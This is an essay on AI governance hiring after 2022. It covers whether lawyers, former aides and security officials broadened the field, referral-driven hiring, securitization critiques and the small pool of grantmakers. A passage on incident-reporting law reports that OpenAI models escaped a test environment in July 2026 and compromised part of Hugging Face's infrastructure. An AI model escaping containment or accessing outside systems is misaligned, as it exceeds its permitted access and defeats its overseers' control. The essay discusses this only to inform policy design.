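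Context may also be harder to acquire than one would expect from a course catalogue. Lack of it kept well-qualified lawyers out of the Legal Priorities Project in 2022. Zurek found that jobs in programme management and field-building usually need people who already understand the field, partly because much of that understanding is tacit. Two people whom Clarke consulted about technical work said that an outside specialist can answer a well-defined question on contract, but that important questions, such as how good decentralised AI training will become, often need redefining along the way. A lawyer can learn in six days why people worry about losing control of AI, but would need much longer to learn how to judge which of five bills would make that less likely.

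Political experience may teach less than it appears to. A grantmaker working on AI governance told Zurek that feedback in policy work is slow and weak, so even advocates have little idea which of their actions helped, and often disagree strongly about it. Zurek disclosed that this person had entered grantmaking early in their career. The argument is persuasive about outcomes. 80,000 Hours describes how Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, while deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegally made fentanyl. The argument is less persuasive about procedure, since an aide whose bill dies in committee finds out fairly soon and often knows who blocked it. Such experience is a good guide to what can pass, but not to what would reduce catastrophic risk.

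### What experience changes in an incident-reporting bill

Suppose a think tank proposes requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to the government promptly. A researcher can make the general case for the rule. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that models may show unexpected capabilities after release and that audits before release may not prevent every incident. Someone who has drafted statutes or litigated over them would say that the proposal is not yet a law, and would first ask who has the power to impose it.

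CSET distinguishes between mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting, and reports by the public and journalists. An American agency can make reporting mandatory only if a statute authorizes it, so a lawyer would look for an existing statute that covers AI developers or, if there were none, draft a new one. A former legislative aide would add that the choice of agency affects which congressional committees take an interest. The House science committee has jurisdiction over the National Institute of Standards and Technology, while the Energy and Commerce Committee deals with commercial regulation of AI. The appropriations committees control agency budgets, and without money for analysts, an agency would leave most reports unexamined.

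The Federation of American Scientists noted in its proposal for a reporting hub that "AI safety incident" has no universally agreed definition. It borrowed two definitions from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, to cover both confirmed harms and situations likely to lead to harm.

A statute's wording can determine which incidents it covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* understandably treats incident reporting as something that happens after a model's deployment. But a statute that defined an incident as harm caused by a deployed product might not have covered this attack, because it happened during an internal test.

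OpenAI reported the events to the European AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* questions how firmly the Act requires such reports. It also cites assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook for people who write or interpret legislation, is largely about how small changes in a definition of AI change what a law covers.

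"Developers" also needs a definition. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the proposed FRONTIER Act, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to file incident reports. Developers with more revenue and higher spending would have further duties, and the top tier would contain roughly five companies. An earlier draft used revenue alone, so a laboratory with rich investors and no sales could have trained the most advanced models without any duties under the bill.

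To make the requirement enforceable, "promptly" has to become a number of hours, counted from a specified moment, and there has to be a penalty for failing to report. The lawyer would also ask what happens to a report once the government has it. If a plaintiff can obtain it and use it in court, companies will have a reason to interpret "incident" as narrowly as they can.

After these changes, the proposal might require any developer above the computing threshold to tell a named agency, within a fixed number of hours, when one of its models gains unauthorised access to an outside system or causes serious harm. The requirement would apply whether or not the model is on sale, and developers that failed to report would face a civil penalty. This version would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it would not cover a failed escape attempt unless the drafters also included hazards.

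Meanwhile, the former aide would work out who will object. Small developers may complain about cost, and large ones about liability and trade secrets. FAS expected its hub to overlap with a Senate proposal to expand the existing databases of software vulnerabilities, so the people who run or sponsor those databases would want a say. State legislators would object if the federal rule displaced their own. An experienced aide tries to hear these objections before anyone introduces the bill, while the text is still easy to change.

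The example is a fairly strong argument for hiring such people. However, the LessWrong post had publicly pointed out the revenue loophole in the earlier draft, which professional drafters had presumably worked on, so careful readers outside government can evidently find loopholes that professionals leave in. The lawyer and the aide have also made the think tank's existing idea much more likely to work without having any reason to ask whether incident reporting is a good use of the field's limited influence.

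### Wider skills and wider views

The strongest argument that experienced hires broadened the field concerns their contacts. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* gives a composite portrait of the "policy lead" that employers want, someone who has worked directly with government and can get material in front of the right people. 80,000 Hours points out that politicians rely on people they trust because they lack the time to become expert in every subject. A think tank that employs one of those trusted people can reach offices that used to ignore it.

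Any one hire's reach is limited, however. Jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan, and 80,000 Hours warns that a past association with one party can shut a person out of many roles under the other. Ten former aides to ten members of the same party would have impressive contacts, but many of those contacts would overlap.

Employers' statements give less support to the idea that newcomers bring different standards of evidence. The research skills on Clarke's list include a "scout mindset" (wanting to see things as they are rather than as one wishes), "reasoning transparency" and sensitivity to the scale of a problem. These may well be good standards, but the terms are already familiar in effective altruism. Litigators learn to build the best case for one side and diplomats learn to leave some things unsaid, but employers who select for the field's existing standards will tend to hire those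 who already reason as its researchers do.

Employers screen more strictly for beliefs about AI risk. BlueDot reports that candidates don't need years of AI safety experience, but they must have engaged seriously enough with the risk to explain why the work matters to them, and ideally have made career choices that show it. None of these accounts mentions an employer who wanted someone because she doubted the field's view of the danger. This makes practical sense, because an organisation that exists to reduce catastrophic risk has little use for a researcher who thinks the risk is imaginary. But it means that experienced hires are most likely to resemble their new colleagues in their view of AI risk, which is the belief that most distinguishes those colleagues from people outside the field.

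She may still disagree with them about remedies. For example, someone who has watched a regulator struggle with an impossible mandate might prefer liability rules to a licensing scheme. This hiring is therefore more likely to have broadened views about what to do than views about how dangerous AI is, although the employers' statements don't establish either.

Those statements also don't imply anything about gender, race or class, and in Washington they may even narrow the range of nationalities. Most federal jobs require American citizenship, so a think tank that insists on federal experience will recruit mostly Americans.

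### Stated needs and actual hires

Job advertisements are more direct evidence of hiring than interviews are, and they show strong demand for policy skills. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analysed AI safety and security vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026. The board had marked 24% of all the vacancies, and 34% of the 349 leadership posts, as needing policy skills.

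Only 44 vacancies, or 1.2%, had a legal label. Zurek inferred that legal skills were not in high demand and that the field probably didn't need to attract more people from law. That counts against the idea that lawyers were central to the field's broadening, but the labels may understate demand, because the board records only the most important skills for each job and could have listed a post that suited a lawyer under policy or research. The labels also describe skills rather than seniority, so a "policy" vacancy might suit a former deputy minister or a recent graduate.

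The best evidence on seniority comes from a small sample. The anonymous *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) took 69 open roles directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on one day in June 2026. It classed 46% as explicitly senior and 6% as open to people early in their careers. Only 11 of the roles specified a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four. The sample was not specific to governance, and its senior titles include chiefs of staff and directors who may do no policy work.

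*Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career review published by 80,000 Hours in 2026, says that fast-growing groups often struggle to fill senior management and operations posts. MATS found that the strongest signal in hiring was having worked with the candidate, or hearing a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. A career official from outside the field is unlikely to have worked with the people hiring or with colleagues they trust. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described entering AI safety as their most complicated career move.

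GovAI's autumn 2026 advertisement shows the gap between wanting experienced people and having a way to bring them in. Its seasonal fellowship takes 60 to 70 people twice a year, whereas the new manager "might" try out a dedicated programme for senior visitors in the first year. Zurek guessed that governance fellowships across the field produce several hundred graduates a year, and she found no route of comparable scale for experienced professionals. This doesn't show that employers failed to recruit the people they wanted, because a shortage can persist when demand grows faster than hiring. But employers' statements over three years that they needed experience don't show how much of it they acquired.

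## The case that one narrow group gave way to another

On a less flattering interpretation, think tanks did hire people with government experience, but this did not broaden the field. Philosophers and economists from a few universities gave way to officials, lawyers and security analysts in Washington, London and Brussels, many of whom had studied at the same universities. Entry to these professions depends on credentials, security clearances, citizenship and location, and their members see AI mainly in terms of national security and competition with China. People already harmed by AI are as absent from the field as before.

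None of the main critics makes this whole argument. In 2023 they mostly objected to effective altruists gaining influence in Washington, and the objections to security thinking came largely in 2025 and 2026.

### Politico on Horizon and RAND

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through Horizon, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in Washington. The Senate majority leader's three chief allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for a senator who was proposing licences for AI developers. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND $5.5 million that April for research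 on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity, both to be spent at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny.

The critics Bordelon quoted had two complaints. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest in fellows drafting AI laws when their funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected to the network's uniformity. She called its members "so homogenous in their ideology" and said this made them better coordinated than their opponents. She expected them to push for licensing rules that only the largest companies could meet.

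Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, and did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. But Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The document suggests that sharing those interests could help an early applicant, but not that applicants had to hold particular beliefs.

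Bordelon also reported that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in April 2023. Alstott said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said the document was not yet final and that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions.

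In December, Politico reported that RAND researchers were important in shaping the requirements of President Biden's executive order on AI, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and become an "influence operation", a remark repeated by Liberty Nation, a partisan outlet. Hiday replied that RAND exists to research important subjects and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

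This reporting is good evidence that the field had gained access to government, but much weaker evidence that one elite had replaced another. Politico described both Matheny and Alstott as prominent effective altruists, and both had worked in the Biden White House, so they would count as members of both the old elite and the new one. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a nonprofit help lawmakers understand A.I.?* reported that most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, so they don't fit the description of Washington insiders.

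Some of the hostility also suggests that the two groups had not merged. A biosecurity researcher in Washington called the newcomers' arrival "an epic infiltration" in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. At RAND, an employee told a staff meeting in October 2023 that the link with Open Philanthropy could damage RAND's reputation for objectivity, according to a second-hand account in CryptoRank's *RAND’s role in shaping Biden’s AI policy*. If career policy staff were worried about effective altruists taking over, they evidently did not think that career staff had already replaced the effective altruists.

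### The First Monday study

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues turned the complaint about uniformity into a scholarly argument in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They described AI safety as an "epistemic community", one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

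They concluded that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. In their example, an imaginary computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. The student then builds language models at a technology company while reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Members like this student spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community continues to influence debates about AI.

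Ahmed explained the study's origins in a podcast episode, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). She and her colleagues began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field, and she wanted to know how outsiders entered it. Some were computer science professors who took a grant to free themselves from teaching and didn't look into the ideas behind the money. Others told her that they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue, said, without giving a breakdown, that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and he asked how much room that left for other views.

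The study is mainly evidence about the group that officials and lawyers are supposed to have replaced. It looked at places where committed members gather, so it was likely to find shared vocabulary and miss people who do the work without joining in. A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drew on the study to warn about monoculture and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It proposed rules for publishing and verifying research so that outsiders could challenge even a close-knit group.

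The study's more useful contribution here is the idea of a loop between recruitment and research. Former defence officials who read one another's memos and recommend one another for jobs could sustain that loop just as well as effective altruists.

### Clearances, citizenship and location

Location is the easiest of the new filters to document. According to Rutgers, Horizon's 2027 fellows must have the right to work in the United States and live in or around Washington during their placement. This excludes people who can't live there, however much they know about AI. Fellows there can join a network of more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University.

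The evidence on credentials is patchier. Many applicants to the Legal Priorities Project's summer institute came from leading law schools, but they were applying for a short course rather than a job. Horizon accepts people straight from university.

Citizenship and security clearances matter more as governments restrict information about AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company then suspended access for every customer. Ten days earlier, an executive order had provided for the government to preview certain models before release, with a classified threshold for deciding which ones. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argued that such measures move decisions about access out of ordinary politics and leave most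 people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say.

RUSI was writing about access to models, but the same restrictions could affect hiring. If a German researcher in London isn't allowed to use a model or see a threshold, she can't evaluate it, so a think tank that wants to advise on either has a reason to prefer an American with a security clearance. This pressure is probably weaker in Brussels, because the European AI Office's powers to evaluate models come from a published law, which also lets it bring in independent experts.

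Supporters of such hiring can reply that influencing policy requires people whom governments trust. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggested pairing AI safety institutes with national-security agencies, so that classified data and operational experience could inform the institutes' tests. This is sensible for judging whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, since governments won't publish everything they know about how to build one. Zwetsloot made the broader point to Politico that government offices need their own technical experts partly to avoid "being overpowered by corporate lobbying".

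In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, defended the use of experts paid by outside organisations. He said that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff, and that both Biden and Trump had used the same legal authority to hire AI experts.

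These replies are fairly persuasive about why a think tank should hire some such people. But they also support the claim about selection, because if a government trusts people who are citizens, hold clearances and have worked for it before, a field that hires for trust will select for those things too. The case for hiring them is also much stronger for classified weapons assessments than for work such as writing an incident-reporting bill, which needs legal skill but no clearance.

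### The security framing

Critics of the security framing often call it "securitization", which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures outside normal politics. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for securitization in 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and recorded which codes appeared often and which appeared together.

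Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found two patterns in government documents. Some documents named an enemy and called for urgent action, while others described risks without a clear culprit and proposed ordinary regulation. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, referred to China 696 times in its report. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codes applied to that report and "regulation" 3.34%. In Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. They attributed the difference mainly to each body's structure and mandate.

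Technical organisations mostly wrote about a danger to all of humanity. One exception was Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which presented the United States as the free world's representative, under threat from China.

The results fit the claim that security professionals bring a distinctive framing, but don't establish it. The commission's report dates from Trump's first term and the executive order from Biden's, so the change of administration could explain part of the gap. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered this and found the evidence inconclusive. More importantly, their study compared institutions rather than people. An analyst at the Pentagon may have written about adversaries because she was trained to, or because she was writing for the Pentagon. If it was because of who she was writing for, she might write quite differently at GovAI.

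The British government's AI Safety Institute, for example, changed its framing much more visibly than its leadership. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but its chief technology officer is Jade Leung, who helped to found GovAI in the field's early days.

The China framing may not have been new to the field either. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that Silicon Valley and the US government had been promoting the idea of an AI race with China for about ten years. She compared this with the 1980s, when people in the American military and at Stanford presented Japan's AI programme as a military threat and used it to raise research money. The hosts of *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarised her as saying that much of AI safety is rooted in American hostility to China. If she is right, the experienced hires reinforced a framing the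 field already had. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give some reason to doubt this. Most of the technical statements they read called for international cooperation, though they read only a few prominent texts.

Companies also have reasons to talk about China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that major AI companies had thoroughly adopted the language of national security when they answered the American government's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. It argued that once officials equate AI leadership with national survival, the case against regulation becomes almost irresistible. Think tanks, whoever they employ, might therefore write about China because the officials they want to persuade are already thinking about it.

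A security framing can still serve the field's original aims. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears AI-assisted biological weapons and makes developers limit what their models can do in biology, which would also protect other countries. Tighter security meant to stop China from copying a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) would also keep them from terrorists. But the same framing could lead states to take more risks to win a race. These arguments are about whether the framing does good, and a field in which everyone held it would be homogeneous even if they were all correct.

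### How one hire could affect the next

The view needs an explanation of how a few security-trained hires could narrow a whole organisation. Suppose a think tank hires a former defence official to work on advanced AI. She could study how automated welfare decisions go wrong or how a foreign state might steal a model, and she chooses model theft because she knows how intelligence services operate. She interviews former colleagues because they return her calls and she can judge what they tell her. Then she writes a memo for a defence committee's staff in the format they are used to.

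The committee asks for a briefing, and the think tank's director reports it to funders as a success. When the next post opens, the director looks for someone who could have written that memo. A labour economist or a welfare-rights lawyer would do badly by that standard, although nobody has decided to exclude them. After a few rounds of hiring, the director may sincerely believe that security people are the strongest applicants.

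Some evidence supports the early steps. In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), American researchers working on AI and national security wrote that their position "shapes our emphasis" on American regulators and great-power competition, and that it could obscure whose safety comes first. This is the most direct testimony available, because the researchers were describing their own work. But they also undertook to discuss which communities are most exposed to AI-enabled violence and surveillance, so a security background does not determine what someone will write. RUSI is another example, since it is part of the defence world and criticised securitization.

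For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed more than 100 national-security practitioners about AI in military, cyber, intelligence and weapons-related work. Few other people could have answered questions on that subject, so the survey is only an example of how a topic determines whom researchers consult. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) had contributors from RAND, security companies and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and drew on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society. All four of its themes were about security, but its interviews included people outside its contributors' professions.

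No direct evidence supports the last step, in which earlier output becomes the standard for later hires. The departure of GovAI's scholars from government and the courts gives some reason to doubt that it happened there.

### Who is still missing

Raji told Politico that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said the two agendas compete because Congress gives technology so little time that "we get one shot". RAND answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI, which is true of analysts but doesn't address how little time Congress gives to technology.

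Critics made similar points about the wider agenda. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Science, 2023) argued that the prevailing technical approach to AI safety was inadequate, and noted that companies were cutting teams that dealt with harms from current systems. *Whose Safety?* (2026) objected that AI companies design their frameworks for catastrophic risk internally, without democratic deliberation or consulting communities.

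The turn to security may have made this worse. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the British institute's change of name put civil society's concerns outside its scope and made it harder for affected people to contest its work. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, also warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), because "security" usually implies an attacker, whereas "safety" also covers systems that fail by themselves, such as one that escapes human control because of a training error.

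People affected by AI were largely missing from the old field too, so their absence is evidence that the field failed to broaden, not that one group replaced another. Their absence also follows partly from how the field is defined, because a field concerned with catastrophic risk excludes people who work on biased hiring software, whatever their background. In September 2023, according to Politico, civil-society groups such as Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) held their own briefing in Congress. A count of the field's staff would leave out nearly all of them.

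There are small exceptions. CSET's spokeswoman told Politico that some of its researchers emphasised AI's present harms as well as long-term risks. LawAI's Spencer Amdur, a former ACLU litigator, came from that organisation's side of the debate, though as someone who had represented affected people rather than as one of them.

### Two elites or one

Even if every experienced hire came from one narrow profession, the field could be more varied than before. If 100 security professionals joined 100 effective altruists, the Blau index for career background would rise from 0 to 0.50, and it would return to 0 only if the original 100 then left. The claim that one group replaced the other therefore depends as much on who left as on who arrived, but the critics focused on arrivals. At GovAI, most of the standing researchers stayed, so the two groups overlapped.

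That reply works for careers, but it may fail for other traits, such as class and education. If the philosophers and the security analysts both came from professional families and attended the same ten universities, adding the analysts would barely change the field's mix of class and educational backgrounds. None of these critics compared the two groups' class or education.

A proper comparison would take people who joined the same organisations before and after the end of 2022 and record where they studied, their parents' occupations and their citizenship. If the two groups were both narrow and matched closely on all three measures, the field would have much the same elite under new job titles. If the later group came from a wider range of universities, social classes and countries, the claim that the newcomers are also a narrow group would be wrong. The newcomers might instead resemble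 one another but not their predecessors, for instance because nearly all of them are American. In that case, one elite would have replaced another if most of the predecessors had left, but the two would coexist if the predecessors had stayed.

The claim about framing needs a different test. Someone could apply Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's coding method to one think tank's publications, comparing former security officials with colleagues who wrote for the same audience in the same year. If the former officials wrote much more about adversaries and China than their colleagues, their training would be a likely cause, but if everyone's writing had shifted together, the audience in Washington would be a more likely one.

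## The case that the old network still selects

On the third interpretation, AI governance organisations sincerely invited experienced professionals to apply after 2022 but still tended to hire people their staff already knew. Members of the existing community read the applications, wrote the interview questions and decided which organisations received money. A former civil servant could get in if she also knew someone inside and could talk about AI risk as insiders do, but otherwise her twenty years in government might count for less than another applicant's three-month fellowship.

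Most of the evidence on hiring comes from people who were trying to get into the field, and the most detailed evidence on funding comes from a man whose organisation had just lost its funding. Neither source is neutral. Employers and grantmakers (people who evaluate and recommend grants for a philanthropic funder) know far more about how they choose, but they have published little about it.

### Interviews with employers and applicants

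In 2026, two professionals who were themselves trying to move into AI safety ran two rounds of interviews about hiring. For the first round they approached about 20 organisations, and twelve answered. They held seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written reply. Most of these people ran operations, finance or hiring at governance organisations or at groups that train and recruit for the field.

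In the second, larger round, the interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and 7 people who led organisations or matched candidates with jobs.

Referrals came up more than anything else in the first round. Four people said that they usually filled operations and management jobs through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. They might hire someone they had met at a conference or someone a departing employee had recommended. Open advertisements had brought in few applicants, or applicants who knew little about the field. The leader of one small research organisation said that hiring was not among its main problems, because a referral had filled its last difficult operations post. An organisation with good contacts can be satisfied with its hiring without noticing that it is excluding outsiders.

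Reliance on referrals would matter less if employers could judge an outsider's career from her CV. Three organisations in the second round said they found this difficult. A manager who has spent most of her career in AI safety may not know what a deputy director in a health ministry does. One public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, told the interviewers that several people had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The worker's job had largely been to design responses to new problems with too little information, which sounds similar to AI governance work.

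The screening questions were another obstacle. Five people on the employers' side described questions about values that in practice tested how well a candidate knew the community. Interviewers asked candidates which events they had attended and which programmes they had completed, and listened for the right vocabulary. One person who matched candidates with jobs was told to screen for taste, judgement and a distinctive online presence, but was not given definitions of these qualities. Nine of the applicants said they didn't know which signals employers were looking for.

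In the most striking case, a senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. The candidate thought another industry would demand less for a higher post. A slow process can favour insiders without being designed to, because it favours people who can wait. A fellow living on a stipend near the office may find that easier than an official with a family and a notice period. Work tests that require several days in person also create visa problems.

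But employers did hire some outsiders. One organisation hired a senior professional with no experience of AI safety to manage its relations with other institutions. According to the interviewers, this person picked up enough context within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. If such cases are typical, employers who insist on prior context are turning away some of their best candidates. However, nobody reported how many similar appointments had failed. A reader who had run a small AI safety group also doubted that weeks were enough without a lot of individual mentoring.

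Another employer's experience suggests that rejecting experienced people is sometimes correct. Candidates with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in its work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well.

### How far the interviews support the claim

Most of the applicants came forward after reading the interviewers' first article, which was about how hard it is to enter the field, and people who had entered it easily had little reason to respond. The interviewers admitted that they were inclined to find a problem because they were experiencing it themselves, and that they had started out wanting to create a fellowship to solve it.

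The interviews also cover AI safety as a whole, and mainly concern jobs in operations, management and organisation-building. A litigator applying for a research post at LawAI may be treated quite differently. Still, most of GovAI's growth since 2024 has been in operations and management, so this kind of hiring does affect who works in governance organisations. GovAI is also a partial counterexample, because it made knowledge of the field optional when it advertised for a Hiring Specialist.

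A larger problem is that most applicants are rejected, whatever their background. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job on special projects, so it had to turn down 669 people however fairly it chose. An experienced applicant who sends thirty applications and hears nothing learns very little about why.

The volume of applications does give employers a reason to rely on familiar signs. One person in the second round said that a CV gets 30 seconds, while an article cited by the interviewers put the time at about five minutes per candidate. Reading 670 applications would therefore take between six and 56 hours. Somebody with two days to do it will look for things she can recognise quickly, such as a fellowship she did herself. AI-written applications have made this worse. One recruiter described candidates who had tailored their CVs to the job and then couldn't discuss the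 experience listed on them. When anyone can produce a convincing application, a recommendation from a trusted colleague becomes more valuable, so language models may be strengthening the referral network even as the number of applicants grows.

A preference for insiders also accumulates over several stages. Suppose 640 outsiders and 80 insiders apply for jobs at a group of think tanks, and the two groups are equally capable. At each of three stages, an insider has a one-in-two chance of going through and an outsider has a one-in-four chance:

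| | Outsiders | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 640 | 80 |
| After the CV review | 160 | 40 |
| After the interview | 40 | 20 |
| After the work trial | 10 | 10 |

Outsiders make up 89% of the applicants and 50% of those left at the end. The rates are invented, but they show why a varied pool of applicants is weak evidence of who gets hired. An employer could record each applicant's route into the field and compare how far equally strong candidates get, but none appears to have published such figures. The interviews therefore establish that outsiders meet obstacles, but not how much worse their chances are.

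### Commitment and context

Employers in the first round disagreed about what to look for. Some put mission alignment first, reasoning that a committed person can learn the rest of the job, whereas an employer can do little with a capable person who doesn't care about its purpose. Others put professional competence first. They thought that most applicants would already be committed, because few people would otherwise accept the field's pay and obscurity, and that testing hard for commitment mostly drove good candidates away.

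The argument from low pay has weakened. GovAI now offers up to £91,000 for a Hiring Specialist, and an employer with 670 applicants can't assume that they all applied out of concern about AI. If the employers who put commitment first are right, competent people without much commitment should make worse decisions when the mission is at stake, and if those who put competence first are right, committed people without much competence should do the work badly. Both may well be true, but nobody has compared how the two types of hire turn out.

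There is a good case for screening on commitment. GovAI had eight standing researchers in May 2024, so one bad appointment would have been an eighth of that group. Small organisations also find it hard to supervise policy work. An adviser might meet an official alone and decide on the spot which part of a proposal to give up. If her main interest is her next job, she has a reason to give up whatever the official dislikes, and her director may never find out. Employers also can't rely on a course to make her care about the consequences of AI, though a short one can teach her how AI companies train their models.

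The reader who doubted that newcomers can learn the context in only weeks also saw a problem with promotion. An employer who hires someone without much commitment or grasp of strategy must either limit how far that person can rise, which is awkward, or accept that they may one day run the organisation. Another employer might also hire them, because of their experience in the field, for a job that suits them even less.

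These arguments are strong for posts that set an organisation's direction or represent it in private, but weak for a post such as accountant. They are also arguments for selecting on commitment, while most of the screening questions tested context, through signs such as attendance at events and fluency in the vocabulary. A person can have either quality without the other. An arms-control negotiator who began worrying about AI last spring, and has since taken a pay cut to work on it, is committed but knows nobody in the field. A student who spent three years in an AI safety group because her friends were in it may know many people in the field but have no particular wish to spend her career on the problem.

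Familiarity with the field is still some evidence of commitment, since people who care about a subject usually read about it. But it is a better measure of commitment in a student with free evenings and a local group than in a diplomat posted abroad, so scoring their answers the same way will underrate the diplomat.

Some evidence doesn't depend on the community. At least three of the 18 applicants had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. An interviewer could ask what a candidate has given up, or what she would do if the organisation's funder wanted it to drop its main proposal, and neither question requires jargon. Candidates can rehearse answers to these questions too. One applicant was already describing the same career differently depending on whether the employer seemed to care more about commitment or competence.

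Employers came closest to agreement on practical work tests, at least for operations jobs. A test lets a stranger demonstrate her ability without anyone having to interpret her CV. The test helps only if it resembles the job, and one applicant's test covered different skills from those in the job description.

Two employers disagreed about how much research managers, who help researchers plan and finish their projects, need to know about the research itself. One thought that a strong project manager without this knowledge would struggle. The other thought that seniority mattered more because the knowledge takes only weeks to acquire. Both could be right about their own organisations if the role differs between them. Helping a lawyer finish a paper on liability, for example, takes less background than telling her that she has chosen the wrong question.

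### A few dozen grantmakers

Funders determine which organisations can hire, and few people make those funding decisions. In March 2026, a former grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team estimated that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents do this work across AI safety, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. They spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Even if it is wrong by a factor of two, very few people direct a great deal of money. Coefficient Giving said in a job advertisement that it expected its catastrophic-risk division to make around $1 billion in grants in 2026, including grants for biosecurity.

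Grantmakers do more than accept or reject applications. The former grantmaker described changing applicants' budgets, suggesting posts they hadn't thought of, persuading people to found new organisations, and recommending candidates to grantees with vacancies. These recommendations connect the funding network directly to hiring, because a think tank looking for a policy director may ask its grantmaker for names, and she will naturally suggest people she knows.

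Coefficient Giving has paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to give its staff more time to seek out projects themselves. That may well produce better grants, but it favors founders the staff have already heard of. A former official they didn't know could have applied through the open call.

Some of what looks like favouritism may result from overwork. The former grantmaker had regularly seen plausibly fundable proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them. A busy grantmaker can approve an organisation much faster if she already understands it, so established grantees would do better even if she had no preference for them.

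### Green-Lowe's census of funders' staff

The most ambitious attempt to describe these grantmakers is a 2025 census by Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had led the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. He used LinkedIn profiles and the funders' own websites to look up the staff of Open Philanthropy and four smaller funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures. He left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous advisers and did not try to identify them.

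Green-Lowe wanted to know whether the people judging political projects had done political work. He counted someone as an expert in political advocacy only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years after college and had sometimes tried to persuade others to adopt a position as part of that work. He did not count AI policy research, even at a Washington think tank. He found one person who clearly met this standard.

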